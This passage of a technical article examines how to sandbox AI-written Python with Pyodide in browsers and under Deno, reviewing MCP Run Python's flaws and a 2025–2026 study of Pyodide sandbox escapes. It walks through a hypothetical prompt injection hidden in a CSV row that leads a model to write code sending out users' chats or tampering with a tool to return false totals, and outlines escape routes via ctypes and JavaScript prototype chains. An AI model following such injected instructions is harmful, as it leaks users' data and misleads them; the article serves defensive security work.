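With this isolation, files that Python writes in Open WebUI now disappear when the user reloads the page, because browsers tie saved data to an origin and an opaque origin doesn't last. An administrator can turn on a setting that keeps the files, but it also brings back the same-origin worker and its risk. The frame also can't use the user's session to request an attachment, so the surrounding page has to pass the file in.

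### Limiting where the code can send data

The frame in Open WebUI can still contact outside servers, which OSV lists among the features the fix preserves. This access is useful for code that needs public data, but hostile code can also use it to send out anything inside the frame, including the user's spreadsheet.

A content security policy can close most of this gap. MDN's *Content-Security-Policy* describes the `connect-src` directive, which lists the addresses that scripts may contact through `fetch`, WebSocket connections and several similar functions. Images and fonts have their own directives, and an image request can also carry data. A developer should therefore also set `default-src`, which applies to resource types without their own directive.

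The policy has to apply where Python runs. A worker loaded from its own URL follows the policy that the server sends with the worker's script, so setting a policy on the page alone may not be enough. The policy also has to let Pyodide download its own files and packages. Hosting copies of them is safer than allowing a large public site where an attacker can also upload files. Open WebUI began hosting copies of packages for privacy and offline use. Willison suspected that allowing Claude's container to access GitHub left many ways to leak data.

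These directives don't cover some connections. CentralCSP's *Connection-Allowlist* lists WebRTC, which connects browsers directly to each other, and navigation, in which a page moves to a new address. Running Pyodide in a worker inside the frame helps with navigation, because Python in a worker can't navigate the frame.

Chrome has a newer mechanism that covers all of these. Chrome for Developers' *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026) describes a single list of permitted addresses, where the browser blocks everything else, and gives AI-generated code as one of its main uses. Helme's *Connection Allowlist* explains that the browser also blocks redirects by default, because a permitted server could otherwise forward a request to a forbidden one. The feature arrived in Chrome 152, according to Chrome for Developers' *FedCM* (2026). In September, Report URI's *Connection Allowlist* still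 described it as limited to Chromium-based browsers.

A developer who uses it with Pyodide has to test whether it supports workers, because the trial version applied only to documents. *Intent to Prototype*, a proposal from Chrome's developers, notes that a frame whose HTML the page generates on the spot can't send response headers, and so can't declare its own list. Serving the frame from a real address, as in the earlier example, avoids that problem.

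Open WebUI also lets administrators block Python modules by name, but its documentation says plainly that the list is "not a security boundary".

### A CSV file with hidden instructions

Suppose row 900 of `sales.csv` contains hidden instructions to write code that collects the user's other chats from the site and sends them, along with the sales figures, to an outside server. The model follows the instructions. The chart still appears, so the user has no reason to be suspicious.

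| Where the code runs | Can it read the user's other chats? | Can it send the sales figures away? |
|---|---|---|
| The page's main thread | Yes | Yes |
| A worker on the page's origin | Yes | Yes |
| A sandboxed frame with an opaque origin | No | Yes |
| A worker in that frame, under a policy that permits only listed addresses | No | Only to a listed address, or through a connection the policy misses |

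Even the last arrangement protects less than it appears to from the table, because the model can put data into the code itself. If the conversation includes a customer's phone number, the model can write that number into the Python as text, which brings it into the frame. Willison raised this possibility for canvas, where code couldn't read uploaded files, but injected instructions could cause ChatGPT to gather private information from the conversation and write a program that sent it out. A strict connection policy would prevent that, but giving the frame an opaque origin wouldn't.

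Output that returns to the model is harder to control. The code could print further instructions, and a model with an email tool might follow them and send out the figures. The email would leave from the provider's server, where the browser's policy doesn't apply. Hostile code could also leave a region out of the chart, which no isolation measure would detect.

A Run button gives the user a chance to read the code first. When Willison tried canvas, a dialog warned him that the code could make network requests and asked him to review it carefully. That advice is useful to an experienced programmer like Willison, but not much use to someone who asked for a chart because they can't write Python.

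### Stopping code that doesn't finish

Running model-written code in a worker keeps the page responsive during an endless loop but doesn't stop the loop. The page can stop it at any time by terminating the worker, whatever the code is doing, because the browser shuts down the whole thread. This also destroys the interpreter, along with its variables, loaded packages and in-memory files, so the page has to start Pyodide again.

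An interrupt is gentler. On a desktop computer, pressing Ctrl+C makes the operating system interrupt the running program, but Pyodide has no operating system to do this. The page also can't write to the interpreter's memory, which is private to the worker, as Chatham noted in *Interrupt handling for wasm32-emscripten builds without pthreads*.

Pyodide's *Interrupting execution* describes how a page can interrupt Python running in a web worker by using a `SharedArrayBuffer`, a block of memory that both can read and write. When the user presses a stop button, the page writes the number 2 into the buffer. Pyodide checks the buffer as it runs, and when it finds the 2, it raises a `KeyboardInterrupt` exception in Python and sets the number back to 0. The variables and files survive, so the user can fix the code and continue.

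Compiled C code and JavaScript functions called from Python stop only if they check for interrupts themselves, so a long calculation in a numerical library may keep running for a while after the user presses stop. Python code can also replace the default interrupt handler with its own function, so hostile code can keep running indefinitely. An application that runs untrusted code should try an interrupt first, then end the worker if the code hasn't stopped within a few seconds.

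Browsers allow shared memory only on pages that are isolated from other sites. To isolate a page, the server has to send two headers, `Cross-Origin-Opener-Policy` and `Cross-Origin-Embedder-Policy`. The second can stop the page from loading images or scripts from sites that haven't allowed it. If a Pyodide application runs inside someone else's product, that product has to send both headers too. *MCP Apps*, a bug report, describes a Pyodide application embedded in Claude.ai that couldn't use shared memory because the surrounding page lacked the headers. Ending the worker doesn't require either header.

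### Privacy, cost and trust in the result

NVIDIA points out that browser execution reduces the computing power a provider needs. The code runs on each user's computer, so the provider doesn't have to run a container for each user. However, the provider then depends on those computers working. Open WebUI reports that Microsoft Edge can crash when it runs Pyodide with enhanced security mode on. One suggested fix is to turn that mode off, but this asks users to give up a browser protection in order to run a sandbox.

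The gain in privacy depends on where the data goes. If the page reads the file from the user's disk and the model sees only the column names, the rest of the data never has to leave the computer. Many applications give up this advantage for convenience. Open WebUI, for example, stores attachments and finished charts on its server, though an organisation that hosts the application controls that server. If the model reads the rows to decide what code to write, whoever runs the model also receives them.

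When code runs on the user's machine, the provider also has no reliable way to check what ran. A user can edit the Python, change the data or send back an invented result. This hardly matters for a chart that only the user will see, but if the result is used to grade a student or approve an expense claim, the provider should run the calculation again on a machine it controls.

The server also has to treat data returned from the browser as untrusted input. Python's `pickle` format saves Python objects so that another program can load them, which makes it convenient for moving data between two interpreters. Pyodide's documentation recommends it for sending objects from the server to the browser but warns strongly against the reverse on a public site, because loading a pickle can run code. It suggests a format such as JSON for results sent back to the server.

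## Running Pyodide on a server under Deno's permissions

Some agents, such as one that sorts a company's invoices overnight, work entirely on a server and have no browser page in which to run code. A chat application may also need to run code on a server so that the user can't alter the result. To use Pyodide there, a developer has to load it in a JavaScript runtime such as Node.js or Deno, and the choice of runtime affects what Python can reach through the bridge.

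Node.js gives a program all the access of the account that started it, so if that account can read a file of database passwords, Python running in Pyodide can too. Under Deno, a program can't read or write files, use the network, see environment variables or start other programs unless the developer allows it with flags in the command that starts the program.

The documentation for Denox, a tool for starting Deno from Elixir programs, lists a separate flag for each kind of access. Several accept a list of what to allow, so `--allow-read=./data` lets the program read one folder and `--allow-net=api.example.com` lets it connect to one server. `--allow-all` grants every permission, giving the program about as much access as it would have under Node.js.

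If hostile Python tries to read the server's password file, it can use the bridge to call the JavaScript function that reads files. Deno then checks the file's path against the folders the developer listed and refuses the request. Deno's permission check, rather than Wasm, therefore keeps Python away from the server's files. *Comparison to Alternatives*, by Pydantic, the company behind a widely used Python data-validation library, also treats Deno as the only restriction on what the JavaScript runtime can reach.

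Deno applies these permissions to the whole process. It can't distinguish a request made by Pyodide's package loader from one made by the model's code, so any access Pyodide needs for its own work is also available to that code.

### Willison's demonstration

Running Pyodide under Deno dates back to at least May 2023. Willison was looking for a Python sandbox when he read that Deno could now load Pyodide, as he describes in *Running Python code in a Pyodide sandbox via Deno*.

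His Python program starts Deno as a child process and keeps it open. To run code, the program sends the child process a line of text such as `{"code": "4 + 5"}`. A short script in Deno passes the code to Pyodide and sends back `{"output": 9}`, or the last line of the error message if the code fails. If the child process has crashed, the program starts another.

Willison first ran Deno with a plain `--allow-read`, which lets the code read any file on the machine. After experimenting, he limited read access to the script itself and the folder containing Pyodide's files. His final command granted no network or write access, which made it stricter than the better-known tool that later used the same idea.

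### How MCP Run Python worked

That tool was Pydantic's MCP Run Python. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for a program, called an MCP server, to offer tools and data to applications built on language models. The developer of MCP Run Python called it "weekend work" in a post quoted in Scrapbox's *MCP Run Python*. That April, Willison (2025), in *MCP Run Python*, recognised it as the trick he had explored two years earlier. DSPy, smolagents, langchain-sandbox and the spreadsheet program Grist also adopted Deno and Pyodide.

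Glama's *mcp-run-python* copies the original instructions, which started the server with a single `deno run` command. The command had three permission flags, `-N`, `-R=node_modules` and `-W=node_modules`, followed by the address of Pydantic's package and the word `stdio`, which made the server communicate through standard input and output, the text streams that connect a program to whatever started it. The server could also accept requests over HTTP.

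Once the server is running, the agent requests its list of tools, which contains only `run_python_code`. Willison asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, how many days there are between 1 January 2000 and 18 March 2025. The model called the tool with a five-line script that subtracted one date from the other.

The server then worked out which packages the script needed and installed them. A script could also list its packages in a comment, using a standard Python format. The date calculation needed only the standard library, but Pyodide would have had to download NumPy before running a script that imported it.

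Pyodide ran the script, and the server collected the printed text and the value of the last line. The project's tests, also copied by Glama, show that each reply to the model begins with a status, followed by the output and the returned value. The server returns a NumPy array as a plain list of numbers. If the script uses an undefined variable, the reply contains Python's error message, so the model can correct the script and try again. In Willison's case, the script ran without errors and the model answered 9,208 days.

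### Permissions for downloading packages

The `-N` flag in the command allows network access, while `-R` and `-W` allow reading and writing in the listed folder. According to Glama, all three are needed because Pyodide has to download Python's standard library and packages and keep copies of them. It keeps the copies in `node_modules`, the folder that normally holds a project's JavaScript packages.

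The model's code had the same permissions. With write access to `node_modules`, it could have changed a package that a later run would load, so harmful code might have persisted after the process ended.

Pydantic dealt with this in a later version, after moving the project to a separate repository in September 2025. PyPI's *MCP Run Python* explains that the new version started Deno twice. The first process installed the packages and could write to `node_modules`. The second ran the untrusted code and could only read that folder. According to the source code copied by Glama, both processes worked in a temporary folder that the server deleted when it finished.

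| Access | First version | Later version, installing packages | Later version, running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Any address | Any address | Any address, unless the developer turned it off |
| Reading files | `node_modules` | `node_modules` | `node_modules` |
| Writing files | `node_modules` | `node_modules` | None |
| Environment variables and other programs | None | None | None |

Developers now had to list the packages when they started the server, so the model could no longer add one by importing it. The running code no longer needed the network to fetch packages, but Pydantic left network access on by default.

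### Network access to the host's own services

Because `-N` listed no addresses, Deno allowed connections to all of them, including the loopback address, also called `localhost`, which programs use to contact other programs on the same machine. Developers sometimes leave services that listen only on this address without a password, because other machines can't reach them. Python in MCP Run Python could reach these services because it ran on the same machine.

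OSV's *MCP Run Python Deno Sandbox Misconfiguration Allows SSRF Attacks via Localhost Access* (2026) describes this flaw, CVE-2026-25904, as a danger to local databases and other internal services. It rates the severity as medium (5.8 out of 10). The flaw affects every version up to 0.0.22, the last release, and has no patch. GCVE's *CVE-2026-25904* (2026) records that the software company JFrog assigned the identifier and that the record appeared on 9 February 2026.

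Deno's permissions could have prevented this. In the first version, Pydantic could have limited network access to the sites that host the packages. In the later version, it could have turned off network access for the second process by default.

According to OSV, the package has no setting that works around the flaw. However, Glama's copy of the command-line code has an option to disable networking while Python runs. This option suits a server that uses standard input and output, but it would stop an HTTP server from working, because an HTTP server needs Deno's network permission to listen for requests.

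OSV suggests an environment that denies access to the loopback address as one possible remedy. This usually wouldn't protect cloud metadata services, which OSV also lists as targets, because they tend to have a different address. These services give programs on a rented server information about that server, sometimes including credentials. Blocking all outgoing traffic, which OSV also suggests, would protect the metadata services too.

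### Tampering with the server's JavaScript

The other flaw, CVE-2026-25905, came from running the MCP server and Pyodide in the same JavaScript environment. Python could use the bridge to change the JavaScript that received the agent's requests and returned the results. OSV's *MCP Run Python has a Sandbox Escape & Server Takeover Vulnerability* (2026) describes this as critical but gives it the same medium score of 5.8. The flaw affects the same versions, and an OSV entry from July 2026 lists no patch.

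In OSV's example, an attacker replaces a file-reading tool with one that also sends the files to an outside server. MCP Run Python didn't come with a file-reading tool; its tests check that the server offers only `run_python_code`. The example therefore applies to developers who added their own tools.

An attacker could still do a lot of damage by changing `run_python_code`. Suppose the hidden instructions in row 900 of the sales spreadsheet lead the model to write code that replaces the tool. The first chart looks normal, but the next time someone uses the same server, the altered tool could copy their data or return a false total, which the model would probably report as fact.

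Deno's flags couldn't prevent this because Deno checks permissions when a program tries to use something outside its process, such as a file or a network connection. Replacing one JavaScript function with another only changes memory inside the process, so it doesn't trigger a check. Even a server with no permissions would have had this flaw. Denying network access would have stopped the altered tool from sending the data away directly, but the tool could still have returned a false total.

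Clearing Python's variables between runs doesn't solve the problem either. Pydantic notes that MCP Run Python gave each call fresh global variables. But the interpreter and the JavaScript around it stayed loaded, along with any changes made to them.

The number of people at risk depends on how many share the server process. A server that communicates through standard input and output normally serves only the application that started it, while one that accepts HTTP requests may serve many users at once.

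Willison's earlier design avoided part of this problem. The program that sent the code and read the results ran in a separate process, so the Python code couldn't change it. But the Deno process stayed open between requests, so one script could still have interfered with the next.

### Why Pydantic archived the project

Pydantic archived MCP Run Python on 30 January 2026, ten days before the two vulnerability records appeared. The maintainers wrote in a notice at the top of *MCP Run Python* that there was "no safe way to run Python within pyodide safely with reasonable latency". They warned that Python could run any JavaScript, and so could alter later runs, use any files the runtime could access or exhaust the machine's memory.

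The maintainers didn't blame Pyodide or Deno, which they said were "behaving as advertised" but weren't designed as sandboxes for untrusted code. This is fair to Pyodide but less convincing about Deno, which could have blocked the loopback requests if Pydantic had configured it to.

Speed is an important part of their reason. Starting a new process for each session would have prevented one session from altering the next, but Pydantic measured a start-up time of about 2.7 seconds. Keeping a process open avoids the wait but lets changes carry over. Pydantic turned to Monty, its own Python interpreter. The company therefore has a commercial interest in how Pyodide compares with Monty, but the second vulnerability supports its warning about later runs.

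The old package may still mislead developers who find it on PyPI and miss the notice in its repository. PyPI's description of version 0.0.22, from December 2025, has no warning and lists "Secure Execution" as the first feature.

### Installing packages before removing network access

A developer who still wants to run Pyodide under Deno can use a tighter design. The developer first downloads everything the code will need, then starts a separate process without network access for each session:

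```sh
# While building the application
deno run --allow-net --allow-read=./node_modules \
  --allow-write=./node_modules --node-modules-dir=auto install.ts

# At the start of each session
deno run --cached-only --allow-read=./node_modules \
  --node-modules-dir=auto run.ts
```

The first command has broad access but runs only the developer's installation script. The second runs the model's code, which can read the installed packages but can't write files or contact other machines. The `--cached-only` flag makes Deno use only modules it has already downloaded.

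A contributor, scampion, had proposed something similar for MCP Run Python in *Add offline mode for air-gapped Docker deployments*. A container image would store all the packages and Pyodide would load them from there, so the container could run with no network. The proposal was aimed at organisations such as banks and hospitals, whose servers may have no internet access, but it would also have removed the reason for giving untrusted code network permission. It was still open when Pydantic archived the repository.

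The disadvantage is that the model can use only the packages the developer chose. For an agent that analyses spreadsheets, these might be pandas and Matplotlib. If the model imports any other package, the script fails and the model has to find another way. The developer can at least list the available packages in the model's instructions.

Each session's process should also be separate from the application. The application starts Deno, sends it code through standard input, reads the results from standard output and ends the process when the session is over. Python can still alter the JavaScript in its own process, but no other user depends on that JavaScript. MCP Run Python's helper function, `code_sandbox`, came close to this design. It started a new server that communicated through standard input and output, and the developer could run several blocks of code on it.

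To reduce the wait, the application can start a few processes in advance and give each one to a single session. The idle processes use memory, but starting them early weakens Pydantic's argument that Pyodide can't be both safe and fast enough. An application with steady traffic could have an interpreter ready for most users, though some would still have to wait during sudden bursts of requests.

Code that needs outside data can request it from the application. In the earlier exchange-rate example, the application registered a JavaScript function inside Pyodide, but here the function stays in the application's own process. Python sends a message requesting the euro rate, and the application checks the currency, fetches the rate and sends back a number. Python never gets a JavaScript object from the application, so it can't alter the function or follow references from it to other objects.

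Running Python in a separate process stops it from changing the application, but the application still has to treat every message from that process as untrusted. The Python code might send thousands of requests, or write a false result in the format that the application expects.

### Limiting time and memory

Deno's permission flags don't limit how long code runs. Willison considered adding a timer to the JavaScript that called Pyodide, which would report an error if the code took too long. But an endless loop in Python would keep the timer from ever going off, because Python would be using the only thread on which the timer's JavaScript could run. The application has to time the code from its own process and end the Deno process when the limit is reached.

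Memory is harder to limit. Willison planned to start Deno with a setting that limits the heap, where its JavaScript engine stores objects, to 20 MB, but he hadn't yet tried it. The engine stores a Wasm module's linear memory outside this heap, so a Python list could keep growing without reaching the limit. The setting can still restrict ordinary JavaScript objects, but only if it comes before the script's name in the command. According to Deno's documentation, anything after the name goes to the script as an argument, so a misplaced memory setting imposes no limit. This is riskier than misplacing a permission flag, which leaves the program with too little access.

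Pydantic's maintainers concluded that Deno has no good way to limit memory. Since Pyodide's linear memory can grow to 4 GB, four hostile sessions could use up a server with 16 GB. Running each session in its own process doesn't prevent this. When a Linux machine runs out of memory, the operating system kills a process, which might be the application or its database instead of a hostile session.

The limit therefore has to come from outside Deno. On Linux, a developer can cap the memory of a set of processes with control groups, the operating system feature that Docker uses to limit containers. macOS has no equivalent, which matters because people also run MCP servers on their own computers, as Willison did with MCP Run Python on a Mac.

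Putting Deno in a container solves the memory problem and adds the outer boundary that Tokarev and Pearl recommend. But many developers chose Pyodide to avoid operating containers. Once they have one, they could run ordinary CPython in it with its full range of packages, and Pyodide and Deno would mainly serve as an extra layer of protection.

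## Escapes found in products built on Pyodide, 2025 to 2026

MCP Run Python was one of many products that used Pyodide to run code on a server. Starting in October 2025, researchers at Cyera, a data-security company, tested seven others and found a route from Python to the host in every one. Tokarev and Pearl presented the results on 7 August 2026 at DEF CON 34, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. What an attacker could have gained and how the makers responded varied a lot between products.

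### How the researchers chose the products

The study grew out of separate discoveries in the workflow tool n8n and the spreadsheet Grist. Tokarev and Pearl then wrote a checklist for finding similar products. They searched source code, JavaScript package listings and product documentation for programs that load Pyodide. For each candidate, they checked whether Python could import `ctypes` and use it to find risky functions in the compiled binary. They also identified the JavaScript runtime and worked out which credentials, files and services it could reach. The last step was to build a working escape.

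The researchers looked for products likely to share a flaw they already knew, so the sample wasn't random. A product whose build lacked `ctypes` would have looked unpromising. Their search also found other projects with similar restrictions that they didn't test. The escapes from all seven products tested show that the flaw is common, but they don't show what share of all Pyodide products have it.

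Cyera also has a commercial reason to make data risks look serious. Some of its findings have outside support, because n8n and Grist published security advisories and changed their products, and Hugging Face removed the feature Cyera criticised. The findings on langchain-sandbox, stlite and cibuildwheel rest on Cyera's own testing.

Tokarev and Pearl write that every product had a denylist of Python modules or functions, but their accounts of the individual products describe restrictions inside the interpreter only for n8n, Grist and Cohere's Terrarium. The makers of smolagents and langchain-sandbox relied on Deno. stlite and cibuildwheel use Pyodide mainly to run Python where it otherwise couldn't run.

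| Product | Use | Host | Severity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | Automating business workflows | Node.js | 9.9 (CVE-2025-68668) | Replaced Pyodide with ordinary Python in a separate runner |
| Grist | Spreadsheets with Python formulas | Node.js | 9.1 (CVE-2026-24002) | Moved Pyodide to Deno |
| Terrarium | Running code from users or models | Node.js in a container | 9.3 (CVE-2026-61522) | Archived the project without a fix |
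| smolagents | Building agents that write Python | Deno | 8.3 (CVE-2026-10613) | Removed the Pyodide option |
| langchain-sandbox | Running code for agents | Deno | No CVE | Archived the project |
| stlite | Running Streamlit apps in browsers and on desktops | Node.js, if the developer turns it on | No CVE | No code change |
| cibuildwheel | Building and testing Python packages | Node.js on a build server | No CVE | No code change |

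The severity scores are on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10. They reflect how much damage an attack could do and how easy it would be, but not how many installations are at risk. An attacker needed an account to exploit the n8n flaw, for example, and the Grist flaw affected only servers set up to use Pyodide.

### n8n: blocking functions in a process full of credentials

n8n connects a company's other software. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *N8Scape (Pyodide sandbox escape)*, describe a workflow that receives a sales enquiry from a web form and adds it to the company's customer database. A short Python script in the middle tidies the phone number and removes duplicates. To automate all this, n8n has to hold passwords and access tokens for every system in the workflow.

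That script ran in Pyodide on Node.js. The release notes for n8n's *1.93.0 (2025-05-12)* (2025) list a change that upgraded and sandboxed Pyodide. The version Tokarev and Itach examined blocked the `js` module, Python's usual function for running shell commands, and one path through JavaScript's built-in objects.

They found two ways around these blocks. `ctypes` was still available, and it could reach the compiled function beneath the Python one that n8n had replaced. Pyodide's internal function for evaluating Python code could also run code in a context where n8n's replacements didn't apply. Either route let a script run commands with all the privileges of the n8n process.

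An attacker needed an n8n account with permission to create or edit workflows, which many employees might have. Ordinary users could see only their own workflows and credentials, but after an escape they could edit n8n's database directly, become administrators and see the whole organisation's credentials. Running n8n in a container didn't prevent this, because the container had access to the database.

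n8n also offered Python as a tool for AI agents, so hostile code could have come from a model misled by a prompt injection as well as from an employee.

n8n fixed the flaw by replacing Pyodide with a task runner it had already built, which runs scripts in ordinary Python in a separate process. The runner became an option in version 1.111.0 and the default in 2.0.0, according to Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node*, which reproduces n8n's advisory. n8n explains in *v2.0 Breaking changes* that it removed the Pyodide version to improve security and performance.

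According to *CVE-2025-68668 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the flaw affected versions from 1.0.0 up to but not including 2.0.0. Administrators who couldn't upgrade could switch to the runner if their version had it, turn off Python, or turn off the whole scripting feature.

Tokarev and Pearl date n8n's fix to October 2025, but that seems to be when the flaw was reported. Tokarev and Itach reported it on 27 October and date the patch to 24 December. n8n released the new version in December, according to its release notes, *2.0.0 (2025-12-08)* (2025).

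### Escapes from n8n's replacement

The new runner also restricted what Python code could do from inside the interpreter, and researchers soon got past those restrictions too, through flaws that did not involve WebAssembly. Nehorai (2026), in *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape*, reported a flaw that JFrog rated 8.5. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026) records another escape in February, and NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* describes one that n8n fixed in version 2.10.1 and in updates to two older release lines.

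The damage an escape could do depended on where the runner was. In internal mode, the runner is on the same host as n8n, and an escape could lead to control of the whole n8n instance. In external mode, the runner has its own container. According to GCVE (2026), code that escaped through the flaw Nehorai reported would then run inside that container instead of on the n8n host.

The n8n case is stronger evidence for running code in a separate container than for replacing Pyodide with ordinary Python. Researchers still escaped after n8n changed the interpreter, but administrators who had also moved execution to an external runner risked much less. According to NVD, internal mode was the default, so many administrators may not have had that protection. NVD also warns that an attacker in an external runner might interfere with other tasks on that runner, which is a reason not to share one among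 people who don't trust each other.

### Grist: a formula that could reach the server

Grist users write spreadsheet formulas in Python, so an attacker can put a hostile formula in a document that doesn't look like a program. The formula can run when someone opens or imports the document, without that person writing any code or approving a script.

Grist's developers used the `jsglobals` option and restricted Python's built-in functions. *Cellbreak* (Tokarev, 2026) describes three escape routes that remained: reflection, C functions reached through `ctypes`, and Emscripten functions that run JavaScript in Node.js. A formula that escaped could run commands on the server or read files and environment variables, where administrators often put database passwords.

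Tokarev warns that an attack on Grist's hosted service could expose many customers at once, but he later reports in the same article that the service uses gVisor. gVisor handles a program's system calls itself instead of passing most of them to the machine's kernel. Grist had also long recommended it to organisations that run their own servers. The attack on the hosted service was therefore hypothetical, though the danger was real for servers that used Pyodide.

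Tokarev reported the flaw on 30 December 2025. On 20 January 2026, Grist released version 1.7.9, which runs Pyodide under Deno by default. The DEF CON study dates this change to December, apparently because it again uses the month of the report.

Moving to Deno didn't close the routes out of Python, but escaped code now has only the permissions that Grist gives Deno. Tokarev says the routes he demonstrated no longer reliably let code run commands on the host. Grist still allows its Deno process to read environment variables, so administrators should keep passwords out of that process's environment, even after upgrading.

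Grist also has a setting that skips Deno. Turning it on brings back the original risk, so an administrator who upgraded should check that setting as well as the version number. Tokarev recommends limiting who can write formulas and treating imported documents as possibly hostile.

### Terrarium: a fix that left `ctypes` open

Terrarium is the closest of the seven products to the spreadsheet agent described earlier. Cohere, a language model developer, built it to run Python written by users or models for tasks such as data analysis. It supported NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib. Cohere intended it to run inside a container.

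Terrarium also used `jsglobals`, and one of the objects it gave Python was a stand-in for the browser's `document` object. CERT Coordination Center's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) explains that Cohere had created the stand-in as an ordinary JavaScript object, so Python could follow its prototype chain to the host's global scope and from there to Node.js.

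This flaw, CVE-2026-5752, gave an attacker full administrative rights inside the container. The attacker could read secrets, change files and contact databases or internal services on the container's network. The CERT Coordination Center credits Jeremy Brown, who found the flaw with the help of AI. Cohere fixed it in version 1.0.1.

That version didn't address `ctypes`, which offered another route to the same Node.js process. Tokarev and Pearl say they had reported both problems to Cohere. Cohere archived the project after releasing 1.0.1, leaving the `ctypes` route open. The researchers later obtained a separate identifier for that route, CVE-2026-61522, with help from the security company VulnCheck. In the setup they tested, anyone who could connect to Terrarium could submit code without logging in.

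The CERT Coordination Center wrote in April that Terrarium's end-of-life notice would include advice to upgrade to 1.0.1 or switch to an alternative. Upgrading is no longer enough, because CVE-2026-61522 also affects 1.0.1 and Cohere plans no more patches. Anyone still using Terrarium should replace it, or at least run only trusted code in it and isolate the container from other services.

### smolagents: permission to start other programs

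In n8n, Grist and Terrarium, escaped code had all the access of a Node.js process. Hugging Face's smolagents ran Pyodide under Deno, which could have limited the damage much more, depending on which permissions Hugging Face gave it.

smolagents passes the model's Python to an executor, the component that runs it. The default executor ran on the developer's own machine without Pyodide. In version 1.20.0, Hugging Face added a WebAssembly executor and promoted it as a way to run a model's code safely without Docker. With the next version, Hugging Face recommended WebAssembly alongside Docker and the cloud service E2B for untrusted code.

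Tokarev and Pearl found that the default Deno permissions allowed starting other programs, which Hugging Face had permitted so that agents could run tools. Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, the documentation for version 1.25.0, nevertheless promised strong isolation and described the defaults as the minimum needed.

This permission undid much of the benefit of using Deno. Deno restricts its own process, but any program that process starts runs with the ordinary rights of the user's account. If Deno blocked escaped code from reading a password file, the code could start another program to read it. Hugging Face could have limited the permission to specific programs, but allowing even one flexible program, such as a command shell, would have let the code get around Deno's other limits.

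For a developer running an agent, an escape could therefore expose files and credentials on the machine, including any that the agent needed for its tools. Tokarev and Pearl report that smolagents had about 586,000 downloads in a month, but this figure is a poor measure of how many people were exposed, because it counts repeated downloads and the WebAssembly executor was optional.

The study dates the removal of that executor to May 2026 in its case description but to early 2026 in its summary of outcomes. Hugging Face's records support the May date. Roucher (2026) still advertised Pyodide and Deno as a sandbox in *smolagents 1.25.0*, dated 14 May. By 2 June, Hugging Face's documentation for version 1.26.0 no longer included the executor.

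Hugging Face also corrected its description of the default executor in *smolagents*. In the documentation for version 1.25.0, it called the executor suitable for untrusted code, although it had warned in the announcement of 1.21.0 that the executor wasn't fully isolated. It now states that the executor isn't a security sandbox, and recommends Docker or one of three cloud services for untrusted code. The correction may matter to more developers than the removal of the Pyodide option, because they get the default executor unless they choose another.

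### A disputed claim about langchain-sandbox

langchain-sandbox was a separate project for running code in applications like those built with LangChain, a popular library for working with language models. It also ran Pyodide under Deno, and developers could choose the permissions. Tokarev and Pearl used `ctypes` to reach a C function for running shell commands. They say that the call went through Emscripten's imitation of an operating system instead of Deno's own interface for starting programs, so Deno's permission setting didn't apply.

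If this is right, Deno's permissions are much weaker than they appear. But according to Deno's documentation, a program can't start another without permission. The claim is also hard to reconcile with how WebAssembly works, because Emscripten's imitation has to call a JavaScript function supplied by the host. Deno should check permissions whenever a JavaScript function starts a program, whatever code called it.

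Tokarev's own work on Grist supports the same conclusion. One of his three routes there also used `ctypes` to call a C function for running commands, and he says that Deno's permissions stopped the routes from working reliably. langchain-sandbox could still have been different, because the test process might already have had permission to start programs, or Deno or its Node.js support might have had a bug.

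The escape from Python into Deno is more credible than the claimed bypass of Deno's process permission, because the researchers found similar escapes in the other products. Confirming the bypass would require a test that records the exact Deno version and flags, and a command that actually ran. Until then, developers have no good reason to treat the permission as useless, but they also shouldn't rely on it alone to protect valuable data. The maintainers archived langchain-sandbox after the report, so they are unlikely to settle the question.

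### Who has to isolate the code

The maintainers of stlite and cibuildwheel responded that whoever deploys the software is responsible for isolation, and neither project changed its code. Their position is stronger than it would be for n8n or Terrarium, because people mostly use stlite and cibuildwheel to run Python they already trust.

stlite runs applications written with Streamlit, a Python library for making dashboards and data tools. A developer can package such an application for the desktop with Electron, which combines web pages with access to the computer. By default, stlite keeps Python in the part of Electron that works like a restricted browser page. An optional setting moves it to Node.js so that the application can use folders on the computer. The user's risk comes from installing a malicious application, or one that includes a malicious package.

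With the optional setting on, code that escapes from Pyodide has the permissions of the whole application. People usually expect a desktop program they install to have access to their files, but a developer who makes one folder available to Python may wrongly expect the rest of the disk to stay out of reach.

cibuildwheel builds packages for different operating systems and Python versions and tests them before publication. Its experimental Pyodide mode runs the tests in Pyodide on Node.js. A hostile test could escape and steal the credentials used to publish the package, or alter the package before anyone downloads it. Tokarev and Pearl compare the possible effects to those of the xz-utils backdoor, in which an attacker hid malicious code in a widely used compression tool.

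Pyodide adds little to this risk if the same hostile tests also run elsewhere in the release process. When cibuildwheel tests a package for Windows or macOS, it runs the tests as native programs, which can read any credentials available to them without escaping a sandbox. The Pyodide mode is a new danger mainly for maintainers who assumed it would sandbox code they wouldn't run natively.

Tokarev and Pearl partly agree with the two projects. They accept that a library can leave isolation to the deployer if its documentation is clear about this. But they say a maker who presents a product as isolated should state which attacks the product is meant to withstand, what it assumes about the host and which controls it needs.

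This is a reasonable distinction. Hugging Face promised strong isolation and called its permissions minimal, so developers couldn't be expected to discover that escaped code could start other programs. Cohere offered Terrarium as a sandbox. For stlite and cibuildwheel, a clear warning in the documentation might be enough, since a stronger sandbox could interfere with the file access and testing that people use them for.

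### Whether anyone used the flaws in attacks

Tokarev and Pearl don't report any attacks in the wild. In *Technical Advisory*, Trovato (2026) found no active exploitation of n8n's Pyodide flaw and no public exploit code for it as of 8 January 2026. Five days later, Tokarev and Itach published their technical account, which gave attackers much more information about the flaw.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation of Terrarium's JavaScript flaw in its assessment, which is included in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-5752 (GCVE-0-2026-5752)* (2026). CISA recorded the assessment on 14 April, a week before the CERT Coordination Center published its fuller description. In *DEF CON 34*, a trade-press report published three days after the talk, Underhill (2026) described host resources as potentially exposed.

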